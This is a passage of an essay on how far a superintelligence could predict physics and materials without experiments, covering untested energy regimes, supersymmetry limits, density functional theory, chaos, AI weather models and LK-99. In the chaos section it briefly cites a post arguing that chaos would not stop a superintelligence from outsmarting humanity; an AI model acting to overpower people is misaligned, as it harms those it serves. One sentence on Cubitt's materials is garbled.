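The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, and physicists have measured the magnetism of the electron to about one part in 10¹³. But they make such measurements at energies of a few eV or less, where the expected effect is at most about 10⁻⁵⁵. At the LHC, they have measured a few quantities, such as the mass of the W boson, to one or two parts in 10,000, but they can rarely measure how often a process occurs to better than 1%. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of events, so a precision of 10⁻³⁰ would take about 10⁶⁰ collisions. Each of the two largest LHC detectors had about 10¹⁶ between 2015 and 2018. Physicists could raise the energy instead, but a ring that reached the Planck scale with the LHC's magnets would be more than two thousand light-years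 around.

Two theories can disagree completely about what happens at the Planck scale and still make the same prediction for every measurement anyone could carry out. Such measurements therefore cannot change the prior odds between them, although further reasoning may produce new theories or show that some contradict themselves.

String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, may be an extreme case. The blog post *Data vs theory* quotes Peter Woit's complaint that the theory may allow about 10⁵⁰⁰ vacuum states, each in effect a universe with its own particles and constants. Known physics has about 25 adjustable constants. Suppose physicists knew all of them to ten digits, which is far better than they do, and that the constants' values were spread evenly across the states. Matching every digit would rule out all but one state in 10²⁵⁰, leaving 10²⁵⁰ states.

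### Effects that get through

A tiny effect is hard to see mainly because larger ones hide it. If the known forces cannot produce a process, even a very small contribution to it from higher energies will be noticeable.

In beta decay, for example, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. Neither electromagnetism nor the strong nuclear force can cause this change, but the W boson can. The W boson has a mass of 80 billion eV, while the decay typically releases around a million, so (E/Λ)² is only about 10⁻¹⁰. Physicists were nevertheless studying beta decay by 1900, more than eighty years before anyone produced a W boson. The thesis *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System* calls the weak interaction a prominent exception to decoupling. It contrasts the weak interaction with quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, which physicists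 could discover without knowing the larger theory that contains it.

Even so, beta decay did not reveal the whole law. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory described the decay well without a W boson, as four particles meeting at a point. The measured strength of the decay fixes only the ratio of the W boson's coupling to its mass, so a light boson with a weak coupling would have fitted the data as well as a heavy one with a strong coupling.

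Neutrino masses are similarly ambiguous. The original Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, had massless neutrinos. Around the year 2000, detectors established that neutrinos change from one type to another, which they could not do without mass. If unknown heavy particles are responsible, the mass should be about v²/Λ, where v is the strength of the Higgs field, about 2.5 × 10¹¹ eV. A mass of 0.05 eV then implies

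Λ ≈ (2.5 × 10¹¹)² / 0.05 ≈ 10²⁴ eV,

or about a hundred billion times the LHC's energy. This is an astonishing thing to learn from a neutrino, if it's true. But weaker couplings would put the new particles at lower energies, and neutrinos might also get their mass in the same way as electrons do, in which case there need be no such particles.

The absence of an effect can be informative. The unified theory SU(5), proposed in 1974, implied that protons decay after about 10³¹ years on average. A large tank of water contains far more than 10³¹ protons, so experimenters could test the prediction by watching one tank for decays. They ruled out the simplest version of the theory in the 1980s, and the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since shown that the decay physicists most expected takes more than 10³⁴ years on average. The decay rate falls as 1/Λ⁴, where Λ is the energy at which the physics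 causing the decay begins, so the limit excludes many theories in which Λ is below roughly 10²⁴ eV.

A theory's own equations can also show where it fails. In Fermi's theory, the probability of certain collisions grows with energy and would pass 100% at several hundred billion eV, so something new had to appear below that energy. Physicists later applied the same reasoning to the Standard Model without the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass. Without it, the calculated probability that W bosons scatter off each other would pass 100% at about a trillion eV. So physicists knew before building the LHC that it should find either the Higgs boson or something else that keeps this probability below 100%.

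This is about the best that pure reasoning has done in an unknown regime. It gave a definite energy without any data from that regime, but it did not determine what would be there. With a Higgs boson of the observed mass, the Standard Model's probabilities remain sensible up to vastly higher energies, so there is no similar guarantee that the next accelerator will find something new.

### Theory ahead of experiment

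Several famous predictions correctly described something nobody had yet observed. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. It had unwanted extra solutions, which he first thought described protons. By 1931 he had accepted that they must describe a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in photographs of cosmic rays the following year, though he had not set out to test Dirac's idea.

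Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and the LHC's experiments found it in 2012, as RMF24's *CERN wyłącza Wielki Zderzacz Hadronów* (2026) recounts. But the theory did not predict the particle's mass, which experimenters had to find by searching.

The detection of gravitational waves may be the most impressive example. In 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States picked up a signal from two merging black holes, each about thirty times as heavy as the Sun. The signal matched waveforms that physicists had computed from general relativity, although nobody had tested the theory where gravity was both so strong and changing so fast.

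Better reasoners might have made some of these predictions sooner. Dirac took about three years to interpret his equation correctly, and nobody managed to simulate a full merger until 2005. However, people remember successful predictions better than failed ones. *Defend the integrity of physics* (Ellis and Silk, 2014) lists some elegant theories that failed, including SU(5), Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices, and Fred Hoyle's steady-state universe, which had no beginning. Before the measurements, nothing distinguished the successful theories from these.

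### The superpartners that did not appear

The largest recent disappointment is supersymmetry, the idea that every known type of particle has a heavier partner. Much of its appeal was that it offered a solution to a puzzle about the Higgs boson. On the usual account, heavy particles push the Higgs boson's mass up towards their own. If there are particles at the Planck scale, their contributions to the square of the mass must cancel to more than thirty digits to leave the small observed value. In supersymmetry, the partners' contributions automatically cancel those of the known particles, but only if the partners aren't much heavier than the Higgs boson.

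Physicists call this a naturalness argument. Such arguments favored partners light enough for the LHC to produce (Greco 2026, *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*). Naturalness arguments are weaker than the argument about W bosons because, unlike a probability above 100%, a precise cancellation is possible, though surprising. Some physicists doubt there is anything to explain. *Renormalization, Decoupling and the Hierarchy Problem* (2024) argues that the effect of heavy particles on the Higgs mass also fades if one defines the quantities at low energies, as Appelquist and Carazzone did.

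Sekmen (2025), in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, recalls that her colleagues at CMS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, greeted the first data with "high expectations". They went on to carry out dozens of searches in the data from 2015 to 2018 and found no significant deviation from the Standard Model. More recent results are no better for the theory:

- **Gluinos**, the partners of the particles that bind quarks together: the ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength*, excludes masses up to between 1.6 and 2.5 TeV in models where they decay to light quarks.
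- **Top squarks**, the partners of the top quark: the ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for direct pair production of top squarks*, excludes masses up to 1.06 TeV.
- **Charginos and sleptons**, the partners of force-carrying and Higgs particles and of particles like the electron: the CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production*, excludes masses up to 1.12 and 0.7 TeV respectively.

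The heaviest known particle, the top quark, has a mass of about 0.17 TeV.

These are the most favorable limits from each search, and they assume simplified models with only a few new particles. The Particle Data Group's *Supersymmetric model assumptions* (2026) warns that they should be treated "with extreme care". The CMS limit on top squarks falls to about 0.5 TeV if the lightest superpartner is only slightly lighter than they are, because the decay then leaves less energy to detect. *LHC Run-3, Dark Matter and Supersymmetric Spectra in the Supersymmetric Pati-Salam Model* (2026) finds some more complete models that fit the data with top squarks from 0.9 to 3.5 TeV. Ellis and Silk complained in 2014 that supersymmetry's proponents could always say the superpartners were too heavy to have been seen.

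The LHC still taught us something about supersymmetry. Suppose a physicist in 2008 gave 60% to partner particles within the LHC's reach, 10% to heavier ones and 30% to none at all, and suppose for simplicity that the LHC would certainly have found the light ones. After it finds nothing, her probability for supersymmetry should fall from 70% to 25%. But heavier partners are still a third as likely as none, and only higher energies or more sensitive measurements can change that ratio. The LHC shut down for an upgrade in June 2026, and *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation* (Conover, 2026) reports that the improved machine should switch on in 2030. *CERN oprește din nou cel mai mare accelerator de particule din lume* (Mediafax, 2026) reports that a much larger collider would follow in the 2040s. A superintelligence might find a quicker way to build that collider,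 or a cleverer experiment that makes it unnecessary, but it would still have to wait for the data.

### Can a theory gain support without tests?

The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks that critics underrate the evidence for theories like string theory. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), he argues that each of three things supports a theory: scientists have looked hard for alternatives and found none, similar theories in the same field have usually succeeded when tested, and the theory turns out to explain things it was not designed to explain.

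All three are supposed to support the theory indirectly, by supporting the claim that very few possible theories fit the existing data and still differ on tests within some given range. If there are few, it is unsurprising that nobody finds any others, and if there is only one, it must be the right one. This is legitimate Bayesian reasoning. Its new information comes from the failure of a search for rivals, not from the old data, which would support an undiscovered rival equally well.

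Dawid acknowledges that scientists may have found no alternatives because they weren't clever enough. He replies that if theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, a lack of cleverness probably doesn't explain the lack of rivals. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted almost unanimously before experiments detected the Higgs boson in 2012.

If a superintelligence looked for an alternative to a theory and failed to find one, that would be much better evidence for the theory than our own failure, since lack of cleverness would be a less likely explanation. But it might well find many alternatives quickly, and then the theory humans happened to think of first could no longer be supported by a lack of alternatives.

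Ellis and Silk had objected to an earlier version of Dawid's case. "We cannot know that there are no alternative theories," they wrote, adding that the premise may also be wrong, because gravity may not need to be unified with the other forces. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory, makes the point more generally in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He writes that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that those assumptions may be false. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) grants string theory an interesting claim to uniqueness, but only if the principles behind the Standard Model hold down to the most fundamental level. That is an assumption about an untested regime, so the argument relies on what is in doubt.

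The track record is also less clear than it looks. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that general relativity is an awkward precedent, because Einstein checked his theory against Mercury's orbit as he built it and rival theories were in circulation. Supersymmetry probably belongs on the record too. It offered solutions to several problems at once, including the nature of dark matter, and many experts expected the LHC to find evidence of it, but none has been found.

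Ellis and Silk overstate Dawid's position when they write that he thinks string theory should be taken to be valid. Dawid says that arguments like his have never conclusively confirmed a theory in any science, and he doesn't expect them to do so in physics. He also holds that they carry real weight only where tests have confirmed other theories in the field. The remaining disagreement is about how much these arguments should raise our confidence in a theory. They may be good enough for deciding what to work on, but they are a poor basis for doing something dangerous in conditions that nobody has tried.

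### The laws behind everyday matter

Decoupling creates the difficulties described so far, but it also helps the reasoner. If high-energy physics hardly affects what happens at low energies, the reasoner doesn't need to know it to make low-energy predictions.

Carroll uses this to argue that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are already completely known. They are the Standard Model together with general relativity where gravity is weak, a combination called the Core Theory. The LHC and earlier accelerators have tested it thoroughly up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle. (The LHC's 10¹³ eV is shared among the many constituents of each proton.) Chemical reactions involve a few eV per particle, and a proton in a speeding bullet carries about a hundredth of an eV. Even the nuclear reactions in the Sun stay below 10⁹. For chemistry at 10 eV, unknown physics above 10¹¹ eV should produce corrections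 of the order of

(10 / 10¹¹)² = 10⁻²⁰.

Unknown particles or forces could still exist at low energies, but Carroll argues that they would have to be too feeble or too rare to matter. Colliding electrons with positrons can produce any particle that interacts with electrons. An earlier collider at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, used such collisions to measure how often the Z boson decays into particles that the detectors cannot see, and the three known types of neutrino accounted for all of these decays. So any undiscovered particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV must interact with ordinary matter more weakly than neutrinos do. Of the 10²¹ or so neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts. Stable particles heavier than 10¹¹ eV could have escaped the accelerators, but astronomers' estimates of dark matter allow at most about three per liter. An unknown force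 with a range of more than a tenth of a millimeter must be weaker than gravity, and at the scale of atoms it must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

Carroll admits that this is not a proof. For example, a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain produces it but a cantaloupe does not. Nobody seems to have investigated this possibility carefully, though there is little reason to believe it. The argument also assumes that the coefficients c in the effective theory are around one. A similar naturalness assumption led physicists to expect supersymmetry, which experiments have not found, but here direct measurements also support the conclusion.

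If he is right, the advice to trust a theory only in tested regimes is less restrictive than it sounds. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail, so it might have failed in any new situation, whereas an effective field theory fails, if at all, mainly above a certain energy. A molecule that nobody has made still consists of electrons and nuclei at energies that physicists tested long ago. It may behave unexpectedly, and in that sense enter an untested regime, but explaining its behavior requires no new fundamental law.

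Carroll draws a similar conclusion about technology. He suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was the last new particle or force to find a practical use. Particles discovered since then either take an enormous accelerator to make and vanish almost at once, or barely interact with anything. Later technology, including quantum computers, has come from better ways of handling particles that were already known.

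Unknown laws are rarely the obstacle in chemistry, biology and nanotechnology. A superintelligence designing a drug or a molecular machine could almost certainly ignore quantum gravity. It would still need to work out consequences of the known equations that nobody has computed, and to learn specific facts, such as which proteins a particular patient's liver cells contain.

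## If the laws are known, can their consequences be calculated?

Physicists have known the equation that governs the electrons in silicon since 1926, but nobody has solved it exactly for a solid. They can still predict many of silicon's properties by solving easier equations that give roughly the same answers. How far a superintelligence could replace experiments on new materials therefore depends on how accurate such approximations can get, and on whether it could tell when one had failed.

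### Why nobody solves the exact equation

Describing the 28 electrons of two silicon atoms takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, even on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction. Because electrons repel each other, the chance of finding one in a given place depends on where all the others are, so each extra electron multiplies the count by 1,000. If they did not repel each other, 28 separate lists of 1,000 numbers would be enough.

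Electrons are identical, so many of these numbers repeat. Leaving out the repeats, and allowing for the electrons' spin, reduces the total to about 10⁶², which is still around a trillion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Better hardware hardly helps, because even if computer memory doubled every year, it would take ten years to make room for one more electron.

### Easier equations

The band gap is a good test of the approximations. Electrons in a crystal can have only energies that fall within certain bands. In a semiconductor, the band gap is the range of forbidden energies between the highest filled band and the next one up. It determines the color of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. An LED with a gap of 2.7 eV glows blue, but a calculation that put the gap 20% too low would predict yellow.

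Density functional theory (DFT), which Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham developed in the 1960s, avoids the explosion of numbers. Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the density of electrons at each point in space is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy of the whole system. On the coarse grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. The energy is

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + Eₓ[n],

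where n is the density, T is the energy of motion the electrons would have if they ignored each other, V is their attraction to the nuclei, U is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the cloud of charge, and Eₓ is everything else. The first three terms are manageable. The proof guarantees that an exact formula for Eₓ exists but gives no recipe for it, and physicists have spent sixty years looking for good substitutes.

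The simplest substitute is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats each point in the material as if the electrons around it were spread evenly. LDA usually gives the distances between atoms to within a few percent, but it is poor at predicting band gaps. It gives silicon a gap of about 0.5 eV, less than half the measured 1.17 eV, and predicts that germanium, a semiconductor, is a metal. DFT was always likely to be poor at predicting gaps, because Hohenberg and Kohn's proof concerns the lowest energy, whereas the gap depends on the energies of adding and removing an electron.

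The GW method calculates this more directly. G describes how an added electron moves, and W describes how strongly it repels the others once they have shifted to make room for it. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues compared GW calculations with measurements. A quick version of the method was sometimes off by 20% or more. A fuller version was much closer but still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

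Better answers also cost more. The work grows roughly as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of outer electrons. Suppose LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and suppose for simplicity that the two methods differ only in how they scale:

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

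Better algorithms and faster computers can raise the last figure. In 2020 physicists using the program BerkeleyGW ran GW calculations with more than 10,000 electrons in minutes. They needed better algorithms and the 27,648 graphics processors of Summit, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. But with the N⁴ method, doubling the number of electrons still multiplies the work by 16, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 32 times as many electrons in the same time.

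Some of the remaining errors have known causes. The 2006 calculations held the nuclei still, for example, but the quantum motion of the carbon nuclei in diamond narrows its gap by about 0.3 or 0.4 eV, which accounts for most of the 8% error. A theorist who knows this can include the motion, though this takes more computation. But no present method is guaranteed to keep the error below 1% for a crystal that nobody has made. Different approximations may give different answers, and often the only way to find out which is right, short of making the crystal, is to run a still more demanding calculation.

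Materials scientists mostly deal with this by running a fast, rough calculation on thousands of candidates, running a better one on those that pass, and making only the few that remain. The errors matter much less here because the calculations only have to rank good candidates near the top. This considerably reduces the number of experiments, but the final test still happens in the laboratory.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

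A superintelligence would presumably find better approximations in quantum chemistry than ours. Some theorems bear on whether it could find arbitrarily good ones.

In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons on a lattice is QMA-complete when the magnetic field can differ from site to site. QMA is the class of problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any QMA-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most experts believe no such method exists, even for quantum computers. Schuch and Verstraete also showed that a fast way to compute the exact density functional would solve these problems quickly, so density functional theory probably can't be made both exact and fast for every system.

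In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a stronger result about the spectral gap, the difference between the lowest and next-lowest energy of an entire system. (It is related to the band gap but distinct from it.) They showed that no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide in every case whether an infinite lattice of interacting quantum particles has a gap. For the proof, they constructed materials whose interactions encode a computer program, so that the gap depends on whether the program ever stops.

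These results concern the worst case, and they don't show that the properties of silicon or any other ordinary material are hard to calculate. Nobody has made one of Cubitt's materials, because�whose particles would need an enormous number of internal states. Any real sample is also finite. A problem can be hard in general even when most of the cases people care about can be solved in practice. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet in 2006 mathematicians solved it for 85,900 points from a chip-making application and proved that no shorter tour exists.

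There is also a physical reason to expect ordinary materials to be easier. If finding a material's lowest-energy state were intractable, the material itself would probably not reach that state either. Some materials don't, such as window glass, which never crystallizes. But if a material does settle quickly, a good quantum computer should be able to simulate the process in a reasonable time. This argument does not extend to ordinary computers, and nobody has proved which cases are tractable for them.

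Stephen Wolfram raises a looser version of the worry in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* He holds that the world is full of "computational irreducibility", meaning that the only general way to find out what a system will do is to run its rules step by step. He adds that any such system contains endlessly many "pockets" of regularity where shortcuts exist, and he describes science as the search for them. A bigger brain might use more pockets than we can. If he is right, there is no single answer to whether a superintelligence could calculate the behavior of matter, because it depends on whether there is a shortcut to the particular property it needs. Even without a shortcut, it could run the steps on a fast computer if each step takes little computation.

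### Learned shortcuts and quantum computers

Since about 2020, many of the improvements have come from surrogate models, which are fast models trained to imitate slow calculations or past experiments. AI's success at predicting protein structures encouraged people to try applying it to electrons.

In 2025 Microsoft researchers introduced Skala, a neural network that supplies the missing term Eₓ in DFT. They trained it on roughly 150,000 energies, mostly for small molecules of light elements, which they had calculated with methods that take far more computing time. Skala predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 0.04 eV per molecule, roughly the accuracy chemists want before they trust a calculation in place of a measurement. It takes little more computing time than ordinary DFT. This is strong evidence that a fast formula can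 be more accurate than the ones human theorists had found. It is much weaker evidence about metals and semiconductors, which Skala was not trained on.

Other networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, predict the forces between atoms from their positions, without modeling the electrons. In 2025 Meta and its partners released OMol25, a training set for these networks with more than 100 million DFT calculations that took about six billion processor-hours. A network trained on such data can run thousands of times faster than DFT, but it reproduces the errors in the DFT calculations it was trained on.

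Bowen Deng and colleagues tested three earlier potentials of this kind in 2025 on surfaces, defects and atoms moving between sites. All three underestimated the energies and forces. Their training data came mainly from crystals with atoms near their resting positions, so they modelled materials as softer than they are. Another group found in the same year that potentials which did well at normal pressure became considerably less accurate as the pressure rose towards 1.5 million atmospheres. In both cases, a modest amount of extra training data from the new conditions corrected much of the error. These data came from calculations, not laboratory experiments, but someone first had to notice that the potentials were failing.

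Quantum computers don't need training data. About 280 perfect quantum bits could hold a state with 10⁸⁴ entries, because each added bit doubles the number of entries. But the machine must first get into the right state, and a measurement then yields only one short string of bits. In October 2025 Google reported that its Willow chip had run an algorithm called Quantum Echoes about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could run the best known equivalent. In a related experiment, Google applied the method to two molecules of 15 and 28 atoms, and the results agreed with ordinary magnetic resonance measurements. Ordinary computers could still have simulated those molecules.

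Better methods also extend what ordinary computers can calculate. For years, researchers used a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms from a nitrogen-fixing enzyme as the standard example of a chemical problem that would need a quantum computer. In January 2026 Garnet Chan's group at Caltech reported using ordinary computers to estimate the lowest energy of the usual model of this cluster to about the accuracy chemists want. The group did this partly by better understanding which arrangements of the electrons mattered. We should expect a superintelligence to make such gains often, although we can't know in advance how many remain.

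### Chaos

Cheap and accurate calculation still isn't enough in a chaotic system, because errors in the starting facts grow exponentially. If δ is the initial error and Δ the largest error one can tolerate, a forecast lasts for about

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, says how fast errors grow. Measuring the starting point to one more decimal digit makes δ ten times smaller and adds ln(10)/λ to the forecast, every time. If errors double daily, each digit buys 3.3 days. The tenth digit buys no more than the first and usually costs a great deal more.

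Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example with a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius R of 2 centimeters and stand L = 5 centimeters apart. Two balls on nearly the same path strike a disk at slightly different places, and because its surface is curved, they leave at slightly different angles. By the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R = 5. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, therefore becomes

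5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

after twelve bounces, enough to miss a disk completely. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game beyond that point.

He is too strict about the number of bounces. He says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but the limit is far smaller for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, it is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ meters, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. Vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks would make the forecast fail well before that. His conclusion still holds because ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

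The weather is harder to predict than pinball. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a 1969 paper in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some systems can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, however small the initial error. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from weather patterns of one size to patterns twice as large, and each earlier doubling takes half as long as the one after it. However small the error was at first, it reaches the largest of these patterns in less than 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 days.

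Selz and Craig looked for such a horizon in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* by running a physics-based model of the atmosphere from smaller and smaller initial errors. Reducing the errors to a tenth of today's steadily lengthened the useful forecast. Further cuts helped less and less, and the forecasts leveled off at about 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much forecast error one tolerates, and it comes from a model because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state.

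Much about chaotic systems remains predictable. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris for a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion itself isn't, and they expect a superintelligence to be better at predicting them than we are. They add that this doesn't always work, because in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Predictions also stay accurate for longer when λ is small. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow noticeably, so astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

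One can also control a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. According to AI Impacts, a controller must make the right kind of corrections faster than the errors grow. Heninger notes that good pinball players use a simpler method. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it, and avoid the chaotic parts of the table. The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. That seems right, but corrections require watching the system as it runs, so they don't help someone who hopes to work out everything beforehand.

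### Forecasting weather that has never happened

Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on how surrogate models behave outside their training data, because record-breaking weather keeps occurring. Surrogate weather models are trained on a few decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. Once trained, they run tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based forecasting models and outperform them on most ordinary measures.

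Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether AI models still do well on weather more extreme than anything in their training data for the same place and time of year. In 2020 alone, the team found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records across grid locations and times of year. Three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, forecast these records less accurately than HRES, the best single forecast from the physics-based system of the European weather center ECMWF. The AI forecasts also fell further short of the observed extremes when records were broken by larger margins, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling at each location. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

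Two preprints from October 2026 dispute this. Both point out that these AI models were trained to minimize squared error, and the best way to do that is to forecast an average. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, and 42 °C would be a record. A perfect forecaster who must give one number will say 40 °C. If we grade only the record-breaking days, this forecaster looks two degrees too cold every time, although nothing was wrong with the forecast. HRES simulates a single future, so it isn't pulled towards the average in this way.

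A fairer comparison uses models that give a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but it still trailed the AI models on stricter scores. Some of the AI advantage therefore seems to come from better-adjusted probabilities rather than a better representation of heat waves.

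*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year, including on weather that broke the old records by wider margins. The AI models kept their lead for heat and cold. As the records became more extreme, the lead grew for heat but shrank for wind. The team also found that the ranking of models on older single-number forecasts could reverse depending on which reconstruction of the weather it took as the truth. These results count against the suspicion of Zhang's team, reported by Physics World (2026), that probabilistic models would have similar trouble. But both preprints cover only one year, and neither shows that the models can handle every kind of unprecedented weather.

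A record-breaking day is also a weak test of how a model handles untested conditions, because a day that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the model's training data includes Madrid. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a cleaner experiment on the AI model FourCastNet. They removed every sample with a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5) from the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms. It forecast ordinary weather as well as before but could not forecast the storms' strength. When a storm was already stronger than anything in its tropical training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. A control model retrained after the same amount of data was removed at random did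 fairly well, so the failure came from the missing storms.

The result changed when the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. A model trained without strong Atlantic cyclones could still forecast some of their intensification, apparently because it had learned from those in the Pacific. Equally deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics had not helped, since different physics drives them. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned to a new region, but not to tropical cyclones stronger than those in its training data. These results come from one older model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that newer probabilistic models improve on the physics-based ensemble in several respects over 178 tropical cyclones, but their training data included strong storms, so this was not the same test.

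The clearest failure concerns the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig gave six AI weather models initial errors a thousand times smaller than today's. Results from some implied that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others seemed to show a limit, but it came from rounding noise, which vanished in two of them when the team used a different type of processor. Selz and Craig think the models failed because they were trained on reconstructions of past weather, whose errors are far larger than a butterfly would cause, so the data contained no examples of how tiny errors grow. The failure doesn't seem to harm everyday forecasts, which always start from large errors. But anyone who had used these models to find out how predictable the atmosphere is would have got the wrong answer, despite the models' excellent forecasting record.

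Physics-based models aren't pure deduction either, because they use partly empirical formulas for clouds and other processes too small for their grids. Their advantage is that the equations of motion still hold when temperatures exceed past records. A superintelligence would probably combine physics-based and learned models, and check the learned parts against slower calculations wherever it could.

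### LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a lead mineral containing some copper, conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. If the claim had been true, the material would have transformed electrical engineering. Laboratories around the world tried to make it, and theorists started calculating its properties.

The theorists finished first. Within about ten days, Sinéad Griffin at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several other groups had posted DFT calculations. They found unusually flat energy bands, in which electrons move slowly and affect each other strongly. Many known superconductors have such bands, but so do many materials that aren't superconductors. Griffin did not claim that LK-99 was a superconductor, though plenty of people online read her result that way. Her calculation assumed that the copper atoms sat in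 a particular place in the crystal, which was uncertain.

Calculation has done better with superconductors that physicists understand well. In 2014 theorists predicted that a compound of hydrogen and sulfur would superconduct at around 200 kelvin under roughly two million atmospheres, and the following year experimenters found superconductivity at 203 kelvin in compressed hydrogen sulfide. The conditions were new for the material, but physicists had a reliable theory of how vibrating atoms pair up electrons in it. They have no comparably reliable theory for materials whose electrons interact as strongly as those in LK-99 seemed to.

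The Korean samples also contained copper sulfide, a by-product of the recipe that the calculations had left out. The chemist Prashant Jain noticed that the resistance of LK-99 dropped at about 104 °C, almost exactly the temperature at which copper sulfide is known to change its structure. He recognized the temperature from earlier research, so someone who knew the literature well could have suspected that copper sulfide caused the drop without making a sample. Experimenters in Beijing then measured copper sulfide and saw a similar drop. In August a group at the Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew crystals of LK-99 without the impurity. The crystals were purple and transparent, and had a resistance of millions of ohms.

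## What happened when people relied on calculation in conditions never tried before?

A number of laboratories lost a few weeks of work to false hopes about LK-99. A wrong calculation can do much more harm when the first full trial is also the real event. The best-known examples come from nuclear weapons, space missions and fusion research, where people have had to decide how much to test and how much to leave to calculation.

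### The bomb that nobody tested

In the summer of 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory had two designs for an atomic bomb, one using uranium and one using plutonium. The laboratory exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July, in the Trinity test, but never tested the uranium design. The first uranium bomb to explode was the one dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August, which destroyed the city and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year.

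The bomb succeeded only in the sense that it did what its makers had calculated. On 23 July Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told the officers preparing the attack to expect an explosion equivalent to 12,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Later estimates put the figure at about 15,000 tons.

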